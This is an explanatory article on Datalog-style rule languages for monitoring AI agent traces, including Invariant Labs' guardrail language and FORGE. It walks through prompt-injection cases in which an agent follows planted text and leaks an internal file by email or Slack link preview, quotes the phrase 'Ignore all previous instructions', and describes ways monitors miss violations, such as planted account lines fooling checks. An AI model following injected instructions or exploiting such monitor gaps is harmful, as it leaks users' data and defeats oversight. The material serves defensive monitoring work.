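# Datalog-style query languages over agent execution traces

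## Agent runs, Datalog rules and the idea of a violation query

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as functions that read files, run commands or send email. The program that runs the agent can record every message, tool call and tool output in a form regular enough to load into a database. In a Datalog-style query language, a policy author describes a forbidden pattern of events in a few logical rules, and an engine searches the database for events that fit the pattern. The same rules can run over a stored record after the agent has finished, or during the run before each new action.

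Database researchers developed Datalog in the 1980s for recursive queries over relational data. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) surveyed the first five years of work on it. Its use on agents is recent. Invariant Labs, which builds security tools for agents, introduced a rule language for agent runs in *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024). *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) described FORGE, called PCAS in an earlier version of the paper, which enforces recursive Datalog policies on running agents.

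### What an agent does, and where a check can go

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. In five tool calls, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It then reports success in a closing message.

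A trace is the record of one run's events (messages, tool calls and tool outputs), either fully or partially ordered. A candidate action is a tool call that the agent has proposed but the program has not yet carried out, so a check can still prevent it. In Anthropic's software, a developer can attach a function that runs before every tool call. If the function rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the model receives a rejection message instead of an output. A monitor is the program that evaluates the rules, either before a tool call runs or later on a stored trace.

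A monitor can enforce many policies, such as a payment ceiling or a list of permitted tools, by checking only the candidate action. But Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that harmful sequences seldom show in any single call. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, a deletion because nobody approved it, and a command to a physical device because it came too soon after the previous one. One of the benchmarks they use, STAC, holds 483 recorded attacks in which every call before the last looks benign.

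Two agent runs can end with the same answer and differ only in their sequence of calls. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), one run of an agent that answers questions about code searched the code and read a file before answering, while another run gave the same answer without retrieving anything.

Invariant Labs found a nastier case in two widely used agent products. The user asks the agent to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send back the worst comments over Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack fetches a preview of any link in a message, so data can leave the company even though the agent messages only the user. An attacker who writes an instruction into the spreadsheet can get the agent to include a link whose address contains private data, which the preview request then sends to the attacker's server. Reading the spreadsheet and messaging the user were each fine alone,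 but doing one after the other was dangerous. The vendors have since fixed the problem.

### Seven events

Palumbo and colleagues use an example with the same structure that is small enough to work through by hand. A user wants an agent to summarize a document from a vendor. Someone has planted an instruction in the document, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent follows the instruction.

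| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| e0 | system message: the agent's standing instructions |
| e1 | user message: a request to summarize the vendor document |
| e2 | call to `read_file` on the vendor document |
| e3 | output of e2: the document, including the injected instruction |
| e4 | call to `read_file` on an internal file |
| e5 | output of e4: sensitive contents |
| e6 | call to `send_email`, addressed outside the organization |

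Suppose e6 is still a candidate action. A monitor that looked only at e6 would have little evidence against it, because people routinely send email to outside addresses, and a note thanking the vendor would look much the same. The email is a problem because the agent had already read both a stranger's instruction and the contents of an internal file.

### Facts and rules

A relation is a table with a name and a fixed number of columns, and a fact is one row of it. `call(e6, send_email)` is a fact in the relation `call`, and it means that event e6 is a call to `send_email`. Written out this way, the run becomes eighteen facts:

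```
message(e0, system).     message(e1, user).
call(e2, read_file).     output(e3, e2).
call(e4, read_file).     output(e5, e4).
call(e6, send_email).    recipient(e6, outside_address).
candidate(e6).           external(outside_address).
untrusted(e3).           sensitive(e5).
edge(e0, e1).   edge(e1, e2).   edge(e2, e3).
edge(e3, e4).   edge(e4, e5).   edge(e5, e6).
```

An `edge` fact means that the earlier event may have directly influenced the later one. Together, the edges form the run's dependency graph. In the example, this graph is a simple chain in which each event depends directly on the one before it. FORGE draws more edges, linking each model response to every message in the model's input. A raw log does not contain the facts `untrusted(e3)` and `sensitive(e5)`, so somebody has to decide which sources to distrust and which files to protect.

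A rule derives new facts from facts already at hand. This one describes the leak:

```
violation(Y) :- call(Y, send_email), recipient(Y, R), external(R),
                tainted(Y), has_secret(Y).
```

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The sign means "if", and a comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can stand for any value. The rule means that Y is a violation if Y is a call to `send_email`, its recipient is R, R is external, and Y is tainted and has a secret.

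Y appears in four of the five conditions, so all four must hold for the same event. R also appears twice, which requires the recipient to be on the list of external addresses. Matching on a shared value is called a join, and a Datalog rule expresses one by repeating a variable. To apply the rule, the engine looks for values of Y and R that turn every condition in the body into a known fact, then adds the head, with those values filled in, to the known facts.

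No stored fact mentions `tainted` or `has_secret`. They are derived relations, and their contents come entirely from rules:

```
tainted(X)    :- untrusted(X).
tainted(Y)    :- edge(X, Y), tainted(X).
has_secret(X) :- sensitive(X).
has_secret(Y) :- edge(X, Y), has_secret(X).
```

In the Datalog literature, the stored relations form the extensional database and the derived relations form the intensional database. Ceri and colleagues do not allow a stored relation in the head of a rule, so a policy can add conclusions to a trace but cannot alter the record. They also treat the rules as a fixed mapping from the database's current contents to a set of answers. This suits a monitor, because the policy stays the same as the trace grows with each event.

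The rule `tainted(Y) :- edge(X, Y), tainted(X).` has `tainted` on both sides. This is recursion: an event is tainted if it depends directly on something tainted. Without it, a policy author would need one rule for influence over one step, another for two steps, another for three, and would have to guess where to stop. (FORGE's own policy for this example also has recursive relations for taint and for secrets. The five rules here are a trimmed version.)

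### Running the rules by hand

Evaluation starts from the stored facts and goes in rounds. In each round, the engine applies every rule in every way the facts so far permit and adds any new facts it derives.

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `tainted(e3)`, `has_secret(e5)` |
| 2 | `tainted(e4)`, `has_secret(e6)` |
| 3 | `tainted(e5)` |
| 4 | `tainted(e6)` |
| 5 | `violation(e6)` |
| 6 | none |

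In round 2, for instance, the recursive rule for taint matches with X as e3 and Y as e4, because `edge(e3, e4)` is a stored fact and round 1 added `tainted(e3)`. The engine derives `violation(e6)` in round 5, the first round in which all five of its conditions hold. Round 6 adds no facts, and neither would any later round, so the engine has reached a fixed point and stops. The derivation of the verdict is the chain of rules and facts that leads from `untrusted(e3)` and `sensitive(e5)` to `violation(e6)`.

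More exactly, the result is the least fixed point, which is the smallest set that contains the stored facts and satisfies every rule. Adding `tainted(e0)`, `tainted(e1)` and `tainted(e2)` would break no rule, because the rules only require facts and never forbid them, but the least fixed point leaves those three out because they can't be derived. This is the sensible choice for a monitor, because the monitor then never blocks an action based on a conclusion that has no derivation.

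The order in which the engine tries the rules doesn't affect the result, and neither does the order of conditions within a rule. In Prolog, the logic programming language whose notation Datalog shares, order can matter. Ceri and colleagues swap the rules and reorder the conditions in a two-rule program about cousins, and show that a Prolog interpreter then recurses forever, while the program's meaning in Datalog is unchanged.

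### Negation, one layer at a time

So far every rule works from facts that are present. A monitor also has to act on absence, if only to let harmless actions through:

```
permitted(A) :- candidate(A), not violation(A).
```

No stored fact marks an action as harmless, so the engine treats `violation(A)` as false when it cannot derive it, a convention called negation as failure. This is sound only after the engine has derived every `violation` fact it can. Had the engine applied the convention in round 1, it would have found no `violation(e6)`, concluded `permitted(e6)`, and allowed the email to be sent four rounds before deriving the fact that shows it is a violation.

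The usual remedy is stratified negation. The engine computes a relation completely before any rule negates it, which is possible as long as no relation depends on its own negation. This condition holds if every relation can be given a level number such that the head of each rule has a level at least as high as every relation in the body, and strictly higher than any relation the body negates. In the example, the stored relations get level 0, `tainted`, `has_secret` and `violation` get level 1, and `permitted` gets level 2. The engine finishes level 1 before starting level 2, so it never derives `permitted(e6)`.

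Some sets of rules cannot be numbered this way. In *Modern Datalog*, Krötzsch gives one rule that makes a person underage if they are not an adult, and another that makes them an adult if they are not underage. Given only that Alice is a person, applying both rules at once makes her both. In the next round, each conclusion blocks the other, so she is neither, and the results alternate forever. An engine that applies the rules one at a time does settle, but its answer depends on which rule it applies first. A security policy that behaved this way would be useless, so engines for stratified Datalog reject such programs.

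The final decision in Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE has the same form as `permitted`. FORGE authorizes an action if the caller has proved its identity, at least one allow rule matches, and no deny rule matches.

### Why evaluation always ends

FORGE evaluates its policy before each action, so the agent must wait for the result. A policy that could loop forever would let an attacker freeze the system, and Palumbo and colleagues require a policy language to guarantee termination. Datalog guarantees it through a condition on how people write rules. The literature calls this condition safety, which is unrelated to the safety of the agent.

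A rule is safe if a positive condition in its body binds every variable, meaning a condition without `not`. Krötzsch gives as a counterexample a rule under which the largest element is greater than or equal to Y, with no condition on Y whatever. Y could then be anything, and the rule has infinitely many conclusions. Under negation an unbound variable does quieter damage. Take this attempt to catch email that nobody approved:

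```
unapproved(Y) :- call(Y, send_email), not approves(X, Y).
```

Read literally, the rule fires if there is any X at all that is not an approval of Y. The system message is not an approval of e6, so the rule would flag e6 even if a manager had signed it off. The repair takes two rules, one that collects the approved events and one that negates the collection:

```
approved(Y)   :- approves(X, Y).
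unapproved(Y) :- call(Y, send_email), not approved(Y).
```

With safe rules, every value in a derived fact comes from the stored facts or from the text of the rules. The example contains twelve values: seven events, two message roles, two tool names and an address. A one-column relation can therefore hold at most twelve facts, so `tainted`, `has_secret` and `violation` can hold at most thirty-six in total. Each round except the last adds at least one fact, so the process must stop by round 37, and in this example it stopped at round 6.

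The argument fails if rules can create new values. A rule that derives `step(N+1)` from `step(N)` is safe in the sense above, but evaluating it never finishes. Languages that add arithmetic to Datalog have to restrict it or give up the guarantee of termination.

### Describing the forbidden run

A violation query is a rule or set of rules whose answers are the events that break a policy. The five rules for `tainted`, `has_secret` and `violation` together form one such query. In prose, the policy might be that the agent must not send internal material to outsiders after reading untrusted text, and the query describes a run in which the agent does this. Invariant Labs define a violation similarly, as an assignment of trace events to a rule's variables that satisfies every condition in the rule.

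An answer such as e6 identifies a specific event and has a derivation behind it. An empty answer means only that the engine found no listed violation, and the agent may still have done something wrong. For example, if the agent had uploaded the internal file to a website, the condition `call(Y, send_email)` would match nothing and the answer would be empty. Palumbo and colleagues therefore state FORGE's guarantee relative to a policy written before the run. They also require an allow rule to match, which prevents some unlisted violations because an upload tool that no allow rule covers would not run. However, this requires someone to write down everything the agent may legitimately do.

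The guarantee also depends on which facts are recorded. FORGE checks only actions that pass through the points where its developers have attached it. If code inside a tool opens its own network connection, there is no event to match. Kekatos and colleagues ran into a different gap with AgentDojo, a widely used set of recorded agent runs that contains no approval events. A rule that requires earlier approval for a payment therefore flags every payment, just as a keyword search for payment tools would.

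Errors in the other direction are just as easy to produce, because an edge records only that one event may have influenced another. If the model had ignored the planted instruction, and the user had asked in e1 for the internal file to be sent to an outside accountant as well as for the summary, all eighteen facts and the verdict would be the same. To tell the two runs apart, a rule would need a fact about what the user asked for, which the database doesn't contain unless someone decides to record it.

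## Turning messages, tool calls and outputs into facts

Agent software rarely stores a run as rows. It usually keeps a list of chat messages in JSON, a text format in which one record can sit inside another. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* documents a typical version, based on OpenAI's chat format. A tool call has no entry of its own there. It sits inside the assistant message in which the model requested it, and the tool's output follows later as a separate entry. Events e2 and e3 of the running example would look like this:

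```
{ "role": "assistant", "content": null,
  "tool_calls": [
    { "id": "1", "type": "function",
      "function": { "name": "read_file",
                    "arguments": { "path": "vendor.txt" } } } ] }

{ "role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "1",
  "content": "(text of the vendor document)" }
```

The two entries share the value "1", so a program can tell that the second is the result of the first. Without that value, the output would be text with no tool name or file path.

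### A flat schema

An encoder turns a trace into facts by going through it in order, giving every message, call and output an identifier and a position, and putting nested parts in separate relations. Six relations are enough for most policies. Each relation's key is the column, or pair of columns, that identifies a single row.

| Relation | Meaning of a row | Key |
|---|---|---|
| `event(E, S, P)` | event E is at position P in session S | E |
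| `message(E, R)` | E is a message with role R | E |
| `call(E, T)` | E is a call to tool T | E |
| `argument(E, K, V)` | call E has value V for argument K | E and K |
| `output(E, C)` | E is the output of call C | E |
| `content(E, X)` | E has the text X | E |

The whole example then takes twenty-three facts, with `t0`, `t1` and so on standing for the full texts:

```
event(e0, s1, 0).   event(e1, s1, 1).   event(e2, s1, 2).
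event(e3, s1, 3).   event(e4, s1, 4).   event(e5, s1, 5).
event(e6, s1, 6).
message(e0, system).    content(e0, t0).
message(e1, user).      content(e1, t1).
call(e2, read_file).    argument(e2, path, "vendor.txt").
output(e3, e2).         content(e3, t3).
call(e4, read_file).    argument(e4, path, "merger.txt").
output(e5, e4).         content(e5, t5).
call(e6, send_email).   argument(e6, to, "audit@xyz.example").
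candidate(e6).          argument(e6, body, t6).
```

Each assistant message in this run contains one call and no text, so the encoder turns each into one event. A message with text and two calls would become three events.

Rules can derive the labels `recipient`, `external`, `untrusted` and `sensitive` from the log and three short lists, so the labels no longer have to be stored by hand. The policy author keeps one list of the organization's own addresses, one of the files that came from outside, and one of the files to protect.

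```
recipient(E, V) :- argument(E, to, V).
recipient(E, V) :- argument(E, cc, V).
recipient(E, V) :- argument(E, bcc, V).
external(V)     :- recipient(E, V), not internal(V).
untrusted(O)    :- output(O, C), argument(C, path, F), from_outside(F).
sensitive(O)    :- output(O, C), argument(C, path, F), protected(F).
```

The last two rules need the link between output and call because the path is in e2 and the text is in e3. The rule for `external` uses negation because an author can list the organization's own addresses but not everyone else's.

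### Identifiers, arguments and names

A relation is a set, so adding the same row twice changes nothing. If `call` held only a tool name and its arguments, an agent that sent the same payment three times would produce only one fact, and no rule could count the payments. The event identifier makes each call a separate fact. It should be unique across sessions, but the call numbers in a log may not be.

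Systems can store arguments in several ways. FORGE keeps them together as one value, and rules extract individual arguments with helper functions such as `tool_arg_string(action, "to")`. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool an input table with one column per argument, and an output table, so a shopping benchmark with 39 tools needs 78 tables. The output tables have a single column of raw JSON, which each policy has to parse. The schema above uses one row per argument, so one relation covers every tool, and a rule can easily check whether a value occurs in any argument of any call. However, rules need an extra join for each argument they mention. Lists are also awkward, because three addresses under `to` need three rows, and the event and argument name then no longer identify a single row.

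Missing arguments cause problems under all of these layouts. The leak rule requires a `recipient` fact, so an email whose address is under an unexpected name produces no violation. This is a realistic risk because the email tool in that shopping benchmark has separate fields called `recipient`, `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`. Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule for such cases to one of their policies. It denies a tainted call that leaves its tool's destination field empty. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls and compares each rule with the tool's declared arguments before the rule goes live. Of 79 candidate rules that a language model extracted from an airline's policy, eight referred to an argument that their tool did not accept.

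Rules about kinds of action, such as deletions or payments, also need facts recording which tools belong to which kind. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to kinds by looking for keywords in their names, and the results matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled unrelated Slack tools as approvals. For a deployment with a few dozen tools, a hand-written list is probably easier and safer.

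The session column stops an approval from carrying over to a run it wasn't meant for. In a drug-safety system that Palumbo and colleagues tested, each new agent session had to get its own approval before querying the US drug regulator's label database. A message's role doesn't reliably identify its sender, because simulators, wrapper programs and other agents can send messages under the same role. FORGE therefore verifies a certificate, token or key before it creates a fact about who is acting. A policy that mentions hours or days also needs clock times, because positions show that an approval came before a payment but not how long before.

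### A line or a graph

The log does not contain the `edge` facts on which the taint rules depend. The simplest substitute is the order of the entries. *AgentLTL* uses a total order, in which any two calls in a run have a before and an after. It numbers the calls from zero and defines, for example, the first position at which a given tool occurs. If the tool never occurs, that position is undefined and any condition that uses it is false. With positions, taint takes a single rule and no recursion:

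```
tainted(Y) :- untrusted(X), event(X, S, P), event(Y, S, Q), P < Q.
```

This rule gives the right verdict on the seven events because e6 comes after e3. It goes wrong when a later event was not influenced by the earlier one. Suppose the model requests two calls in one message, one to read the vendor document and one to send an email. The model wrote the email before it saw the document, but if the encoder places each output directly after its call, the email comes after the document's text and the rule flags it. Messages with more than one call are common. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, about 34% of the airline turns with tool calls had more than one, as did about 20% of the retail turns with tool calls.

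The problem is worse with several agents. One agent may read the document while another emails a customer in a separate conversation. If the two share a session number, the rule flags the email merely because it was sent after the first agent read the document. If they have separate numbers, the rule misses any connection between them, even when the first agent forwards the document's text to the second.

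FORGE records a partial order instead, in which some pairs of events have no order at all. The model for this is the "happens-before" relation that computer scientists use for networks of machines exchanging messages. FORGE draws its edges at three main kinds of step:

- A model reply depends on every message in the model's input.
- A tool's output depends on the call that started the tool, and on any messages the tool reads.
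- A message sent to another agent depends on the incoming message from which it was produced.

Applied to the running example, the first two of these give fourteen edges into events e2 to e6, where the chain had five:

| Event | Direct dependencies in the chain | Direct dependencies under FORGE's rules |
|---|---|---|
| e2 | e1 | e0, e1 |
| e3 | e2 | e2 |
| e4 | e3 | e0, e1, e2, e3 |
| e5 | e4 | e4 |
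| e6 | e5 | e0, e1, e2, e3, e4, e5 |

The same events are tainted, but e6 is now tainted in round 2 instead of round 4. FORGE links a reply to the whole input because a monitor outside the model cannot determine which messages the model used, so most of these edges will not correspond to any real influence.

A user's message has no cause inside the system. By convention, FORGE makes it depend on the latest message the user could see, which gives the graph a consistent anchor across turns. Palumbo and colleagues state that this is not a causal claim, but it still affects taint tracking. If the agent's last reply was tainted, the taint rules mark the user's next message as tainted too. A policy that accepted only untainted approvals would then reject one that the user had just typed.

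### Extra edges and missing edges

When a rule blocks tainted actions, an extra edge can only add tainted events, which at worst causes a false alarm. A missing edge can hide a leak, so it makes sense to draw an edge when in doubt.

The risks are reversed for a rule that permits an action because of a dependency. One of FORGE's policies for a coding agent blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code, until a security scan has covered every recent edit. A scan covers an edit if the scan passed and depends on that edit, so the agent can't scan first, edit afterwards and then push. But since a model reply depends on its entire input, any scan the agent requests after an edit in the same conversation will depend on that edit, whichever files the scan examines. The published rules don't check the scan's arguments, so if the scanner accepted a path, a clean result for an unrelated folder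 would count as coverage. A stricter version would compare the scan's path with the edit's, which takes one more join.

Edges go missing when information moves through a channel that nobody recorded. In OpenClaw, a personal agent that serves several people through different chat services, all conversations share one set of memory files. A health problem mentioned in a private chat can come up when a manager asks about next week's schedule, even though no message passed between the two conversations. Palumbo and colleagues removed this channel by splitting the agent into four, each with its own memory, and making a single tool the only way for them to communicate, so that FORGE could check and record every exchange. Edges can also arrive late, so FORGE delays each verdict until its copy of the graph includes the action's recorded history.

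### Tracking rows and values instead of events

Events are coarse units, so if an agent reads a table of a thousand receipts and one is suspect, the event graph marks the whole output. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) tracks individual rows instead. In its main example, an agent fills a table of tax-deductible expenses from a table of receipts, and the law lets taxpayers deduct only half the cost of a meal. To enforce this limit, the system has to know which receipt each expense row came from. It can work that out exactly because every operation in a database query has a defined meaning. A language model's path from the rows it reads to the text it writes has no such definition and no intermediate steps to inspect. Data Flow Control therefore covers single queries, and DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind it, named flow between tool calls as the next step.

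*Environment Steering* takes that step by treating a proposed call as a row about to enter the tool's input table. A policy can then require that the product number in an add-to-cart call match a row in the user's order history. If the check fails, the monitor prompts the model to rewrite the arguments as a database query over earlier outputs. This gets around the system's inability to trace rows through the model, because it can trace the rows behind a query.

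Another option is to link events in which the same string appears. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, build graphs of agent runs to help agents find evidence in their own histories. They draw an edge called `feeds` when a web address, file name, path or similar identifier appears in exactly one tool output and then again in the arguments of a later call. If the planted instruction in e3 included `merger.txt`, this would link e3 to e4. It would not link e3 to e6, because they don't match email addresses. Wang and colleagues note that such an edge records reuse of a value and does not prove causation. A missing edge is even weaker evidence that one event did not influence another, since a model can paraphrase or encode what it has read.

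Value matching is more useful for granting permission. One of FORGE's policies lets a tainted agent send something if the destination appears in the user's request or on a list the operator maintains. Even if the agent has already read hostile documents, the destination need not have come from them.

### Who vouches for a fact

Some facts record what the monitoring software observed, for example that the model requested `send_email` with certain arguments. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly state that FORGE's guarantee assumes these observations are faithful. Even if they are, `content(e3, t3)` shows only that the tool returned this text, which may be false.

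The model's own statements deserve the least trust. Yu and colleagues build their facts only from tool results and the user's turns. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, that does not create an approval fact. Otherwise, an attacker who got the agent to repeat a sentence could make the monitor treat it as fact. This restriction also keeps some true facts out of the database. When a relevant fact is missing, a rule that requires an approval blocks the call, while a rule that forbids a call under some condition allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for anything that involves permission.

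Tool results need care as well. A sensible payment policy might flag any transfer to an account that the agent has not met before in the user's records. A naive version accepts a value as known if it appears anywhere in the trace in the format of an account record:

```
known(V) :- account_field(E, V).
```

Here `account_field(E, V)` means that a text pattern found V in event E in that format. Attackers can write in that format too. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line, naming the attacker's account or address, to recorded runs that a check of this kind had flagged. In 94 to 99% of them, the check then passed. The repair is to accept a value only from the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made:

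```
known(V) :- account_field(O, V), output(O, C), call(C, get_transactions).
```

With this binding, the planted line had no effect in any run, and the verdicts on the original runs did not change. A test without an attacker would have shown no difference between the two rules, so developers could easily ship the weaker one. The binding still fails if an attacker can forge the lookup or corrupt the tool behind it.

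A correct fact may also lead to a bad decision. In banking tests by Yu and colleagues, the agent redirected an injected payment to someone already in the account's history in 8 of 288 attacked cases. The payee was known, as the policy required, but the user had not asked for the payment.

### Twelve fields

There is no common schema for agent traces yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found that existing tools record different things and that few schemas cover tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to the outside world together. Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum for enforcement, with twelve fields per event:

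| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Time, agent and run | `timestamp`, `actor`, `session_id` |
| The action and its target | `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` |
| Origin of the data and trust in it | `source`, `trust_domain` |
| Permission | `approval_id` |
| Effect | `state_before`, `state_after` |

They argue that these are easy to record because the software that runs the tools already has them when it makes the call, though `state_after` presumably has to wait until the tool finishes. The three sets of recorded runs they examined contain tools and actions, and some objects and recipients. None has real timestamps or a record of the state before and after each action.

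A column may not be enough to record approvals. Every AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must ask before it changes a booking or an order. τ-bench runs average seven user turns, and in 52.5% of runs the user gives explicit permission before such a change. But that permission is in the text of a user message, so an encoder would still have to recognize it and link it to the right call.

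## How Invariant Labs' guardrail language matches patterns in a trace

A policy author who uses Invariant Labs' language doesn't have to turn the run into relations first, because the rules work directly on the chat log. Each rule starts with `raise` and an error message, followed by a list of conditions. If some events in the trace meet all the conditions, the engine reports the error. This rule covers the leak in the running example, for a company whose addresses end in `@ourcompany.com`:

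```
raise "internal file emailed outside after vendor text" if:
    (doc: ToolCall)
    (secret: ToolCall)
    (mail: ToolCall)
    doc -> mail
    secret -> mail
    doc is tool:read_file({ path: "vendor.txt" })
    secret is tool:read_file({ path: "merger.txt" })
    mail is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$" })
```

### From rule text to verdict

The first three conditions declare typed variables. The main types are `Message`, `ToolCall` and `ToolOutput`, and a variable of type `ToolCall` can stand for any tool call in the trace, here e2, e4 or e6. The flow operator, `->`, requires the event on its left to come before the event on its right. An `is tool:` pattern tests the tool's name and, inside the braces, its arguments.

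The string in the last line is a regular expression, a text pattern written in compact notation. The part in parentheses rejects any text that ends in `@ourcompany.com`, and the rest accepts everything else, so the pattern matches only outside addresses. The same pattern appears in *Advanced Guardrails*, Invariant Labs' manual for the language.

Three variables and three calls give 27 possible assignments. Only e6 is a call to `send_email`, so `mail` must be e6. The file paths match only if `doc` is e2 and `secret` is e4. Both come before e6, and `audit@xyz.example` is an outside address, so only this assignment meets every condition, and the engine raises the error.

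An author who needs the same test in several rules can give it a name:

```
leaves_company(c: ToolCall) :=
    c is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$" })
```

The last line of the rule then becomes `leaves_company(mail)`. Invariant Labs call such a definition a predicate.

`is tool:` also works on outputs, as in `out is tool:read_file`. An output in the chat log has no tool name, so the engine first finds the call with the matching number. In Datalog, a rule writer would express this join as `output(O, C), call(C, read_file)`. Invariant's engine does the join implicitly, which makes rules shorter but dependent on a field that the trace format lists as optional.

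A second arrow, `~>`, matches two events only if no other message stands between them. According to Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, it is mainly used to pair a call with its output. This works when the model requests one call at a time. If one message requests two calls, the log has both calls, then the first output, then the second. Read literally, the definition doesn't pair the second call with its output, because the first output is between them. Comparing the call numbers would be more reliable.

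A rule's author can attach the matched events to the error along with a message, and the engine adds the events' locations in the log. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, the guide that came with an early version of the software, includes a toy rule against search results that mention France. For the result "Paris is the capital of France.", the engine reports characters 24 to 30, the location of the word "France".

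### When a rule applies

Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, give the language its formal meaning. A trace is a sequence t = (t₁, ..., tₙ) of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A rule is a pair (V, C), where V is a set of variables and C is a set of conditions. The rule applies to t if there is an assignment f that maps each variable in V to some element of t such that

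c(f(v₁), ..., f(vₖ)) = 1 for every condition c in C.

If the rule applies, the analyzer adds its error message to a list. The trace passes if the list is empty. In the example, V is {doc, secret, mail}, C contains the two arrows and the three patterns, and f maps the variables to e2, e4 and e6.

The definition lets two variables stand for the same event. If a rule for detecting an agent stuck in a loop only required three `ToolCall` variables to each be a call to `scroll_down`, a single scroll would match all three. Invariant Labs' version therefore orders them with arrows, `call1 -> call2` and `call2 -> call3`. Since no event comes before itself, the variables must stand for three different calls. The rule doesn't require the scrolls to be consecutive, so it would also match an agent that scrolled three times in an hour of productive work.

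The language allows more than the definition does. The definition maps variables only to whole trace elements, but in the paper's rule about leaked keys, one variable ranges over the files inside a call's arguments. According to later documentation, a rule can also refer to parameters outside the trace, such as the current user's name, so the same retrieved document can violate a rule for one user but not another.

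### Earlier does not mean influential

Balunović and colleagues present the arrow as an information flow condition, a term that in program analysis means data from a private source can reach an untrusted destination. Their condition a -> b only requires that a come before b in the trace, so it is true if a is tᵢ and b is tⱼ for some i < j. The engine does not check whether anything from a ended up in b.

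The documentation describes the arrow inconsistently. The early guide calls it a data flow relationship between two "consecutive" tool calls, while *Dataflow Rules* allows any number of steps between them. A rule writer who took "consecutive" literally would expect far fewer alarms than the engine raises.

When a single agent's complete history goes back into the model at every step, the order of events is a reasonable stand-in for information flow. The model's input includes everything that came earlier, so the arrow cannot miss an influence that passed through the recorded conversation. FORGE's edges from the whole input to each reply depend on the same assumption.

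This approach produces false alarms. In Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules*, a user asks an agent to check the inbox and send a report to the manager. One of the emails contains "Ignore all previous instructions". The agent then emails `manager@company.com`, as the user asked, and the rule fires because a suspicious email came before a sent one. Blocking may still be wise, since the report could contain text that the attacker planted. But the rule would have fired on any email to anyone, including one the attacker had not influenced.

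Rule writers can avoid one kind of false alarm by choosing the right type for the left-hand variable. Many published rules connect one call to another, such as `get_inbox` to `send_email`, so they can fire even when the model requested both in one message, before receiving the inbox contents. A rule that starts from the `ToolOutput` of `get_inbox` avoids this as long as the log places the outputs after both calls. The rule for the running example would need the same change, but it would also have to match each output to its call, because the file path is an argument of the call.

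Balunović and colleagues recognize that flow can branch and loop once several agents are involved, and they leave that extension to future work.

### The language as a query language

The example rule translates into one Datalog rule over the relations from the previous section:

```
violation(M) :-
    call(D, read_file),  argument(D, path, "vendor.txt"), event(D, S, P1),
    call(F, read_file),  argument(F, path, "merger.txt"), event(F, S, P2),
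    call(M, send_email), argument(M, to, A),              event(M, S, P3),
    P1 < P3, P2 < P3, not_ours(A).
```

The core of this rule is what database theorists call a conjunctive query, which tests whether any values satisfy a list of conditions joined by "and". Beyond this core, the rule compares positions to implement the arrows and uses `not_ours`, a function from outside the query language, in this case a regular expression. Invariant's language also has a `count` construct for limits on repetition.

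Balunović and colleagues allow any Python function as a predicate, from text patterns to classifiers that look for personal data or injected instructions. A trace has finitely many events, so the engine has finitely many ways to assign them to a rule's variables, and it will finish if every function does. The paper's version tries every assignment, which takes a lot of computation as rules gain variables. The language does not guarantee that a function finishes or that a classifier's answer is right.

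The early guide names Datalog, Python and Rego as inspirations. Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a tool for authorization decisions in cloud software. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that Rego extends Datalog to nested documents such as JSON, and that its queries can list the data that violate a system's expected state. Someone writing an Invariant rule likewise describes the bad case, and the engine searches for it. Invariant's language takes its look, its imports and its way of accessing nested values from Python.

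Invariant's rule body comes from Datalog. All conditions must hold together, a repeated variable expresses a join, and the rule's author states what to find without saying how to search. Datalog also lets rules build on each other's conclusions, which Invariant's language largely lacks. An Invariant rule ends in an error, which no other rule can take as a premise. Predicates allow reuse, but the published ones only abbreviate a test on an event that the rule has already selected.

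The manual and guides show no predicate that refers to itself, and they don't mention a fixed point or any restriction, such as stratification, that recursive rules with negation would need. This is consistent with the FORGE paper, which lists the language as lacking recursive queries. The lack of recursion matters little on a single ordered log, where tracking taint doesn't require it, but it matters more on a dependency graph.

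### Why absence is hard to write

A common policy is that no payment may go out without an earlier approval. The (V, C) definition cannot express this, at least if conditions test only the events that the rule has matched. Suppose a rule fires on a trace that contains a payment and no approval. If we add a valid approval at the very beginning, every matched event is still there, in the same order and with the same neighbors. The same assignment therefore still works, and the rule fires even though the payment is now approved.

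Writing `not` in front of a condition does not help, because in the documentation `not` negates a test on a value the rule already has, as in `not match(...)` on a recipient. Adding a variable `x` that must not be an approval also fails, because almost any event qualifies as `x`. The first `unapproved` rule in Datalog failed for the same reason.

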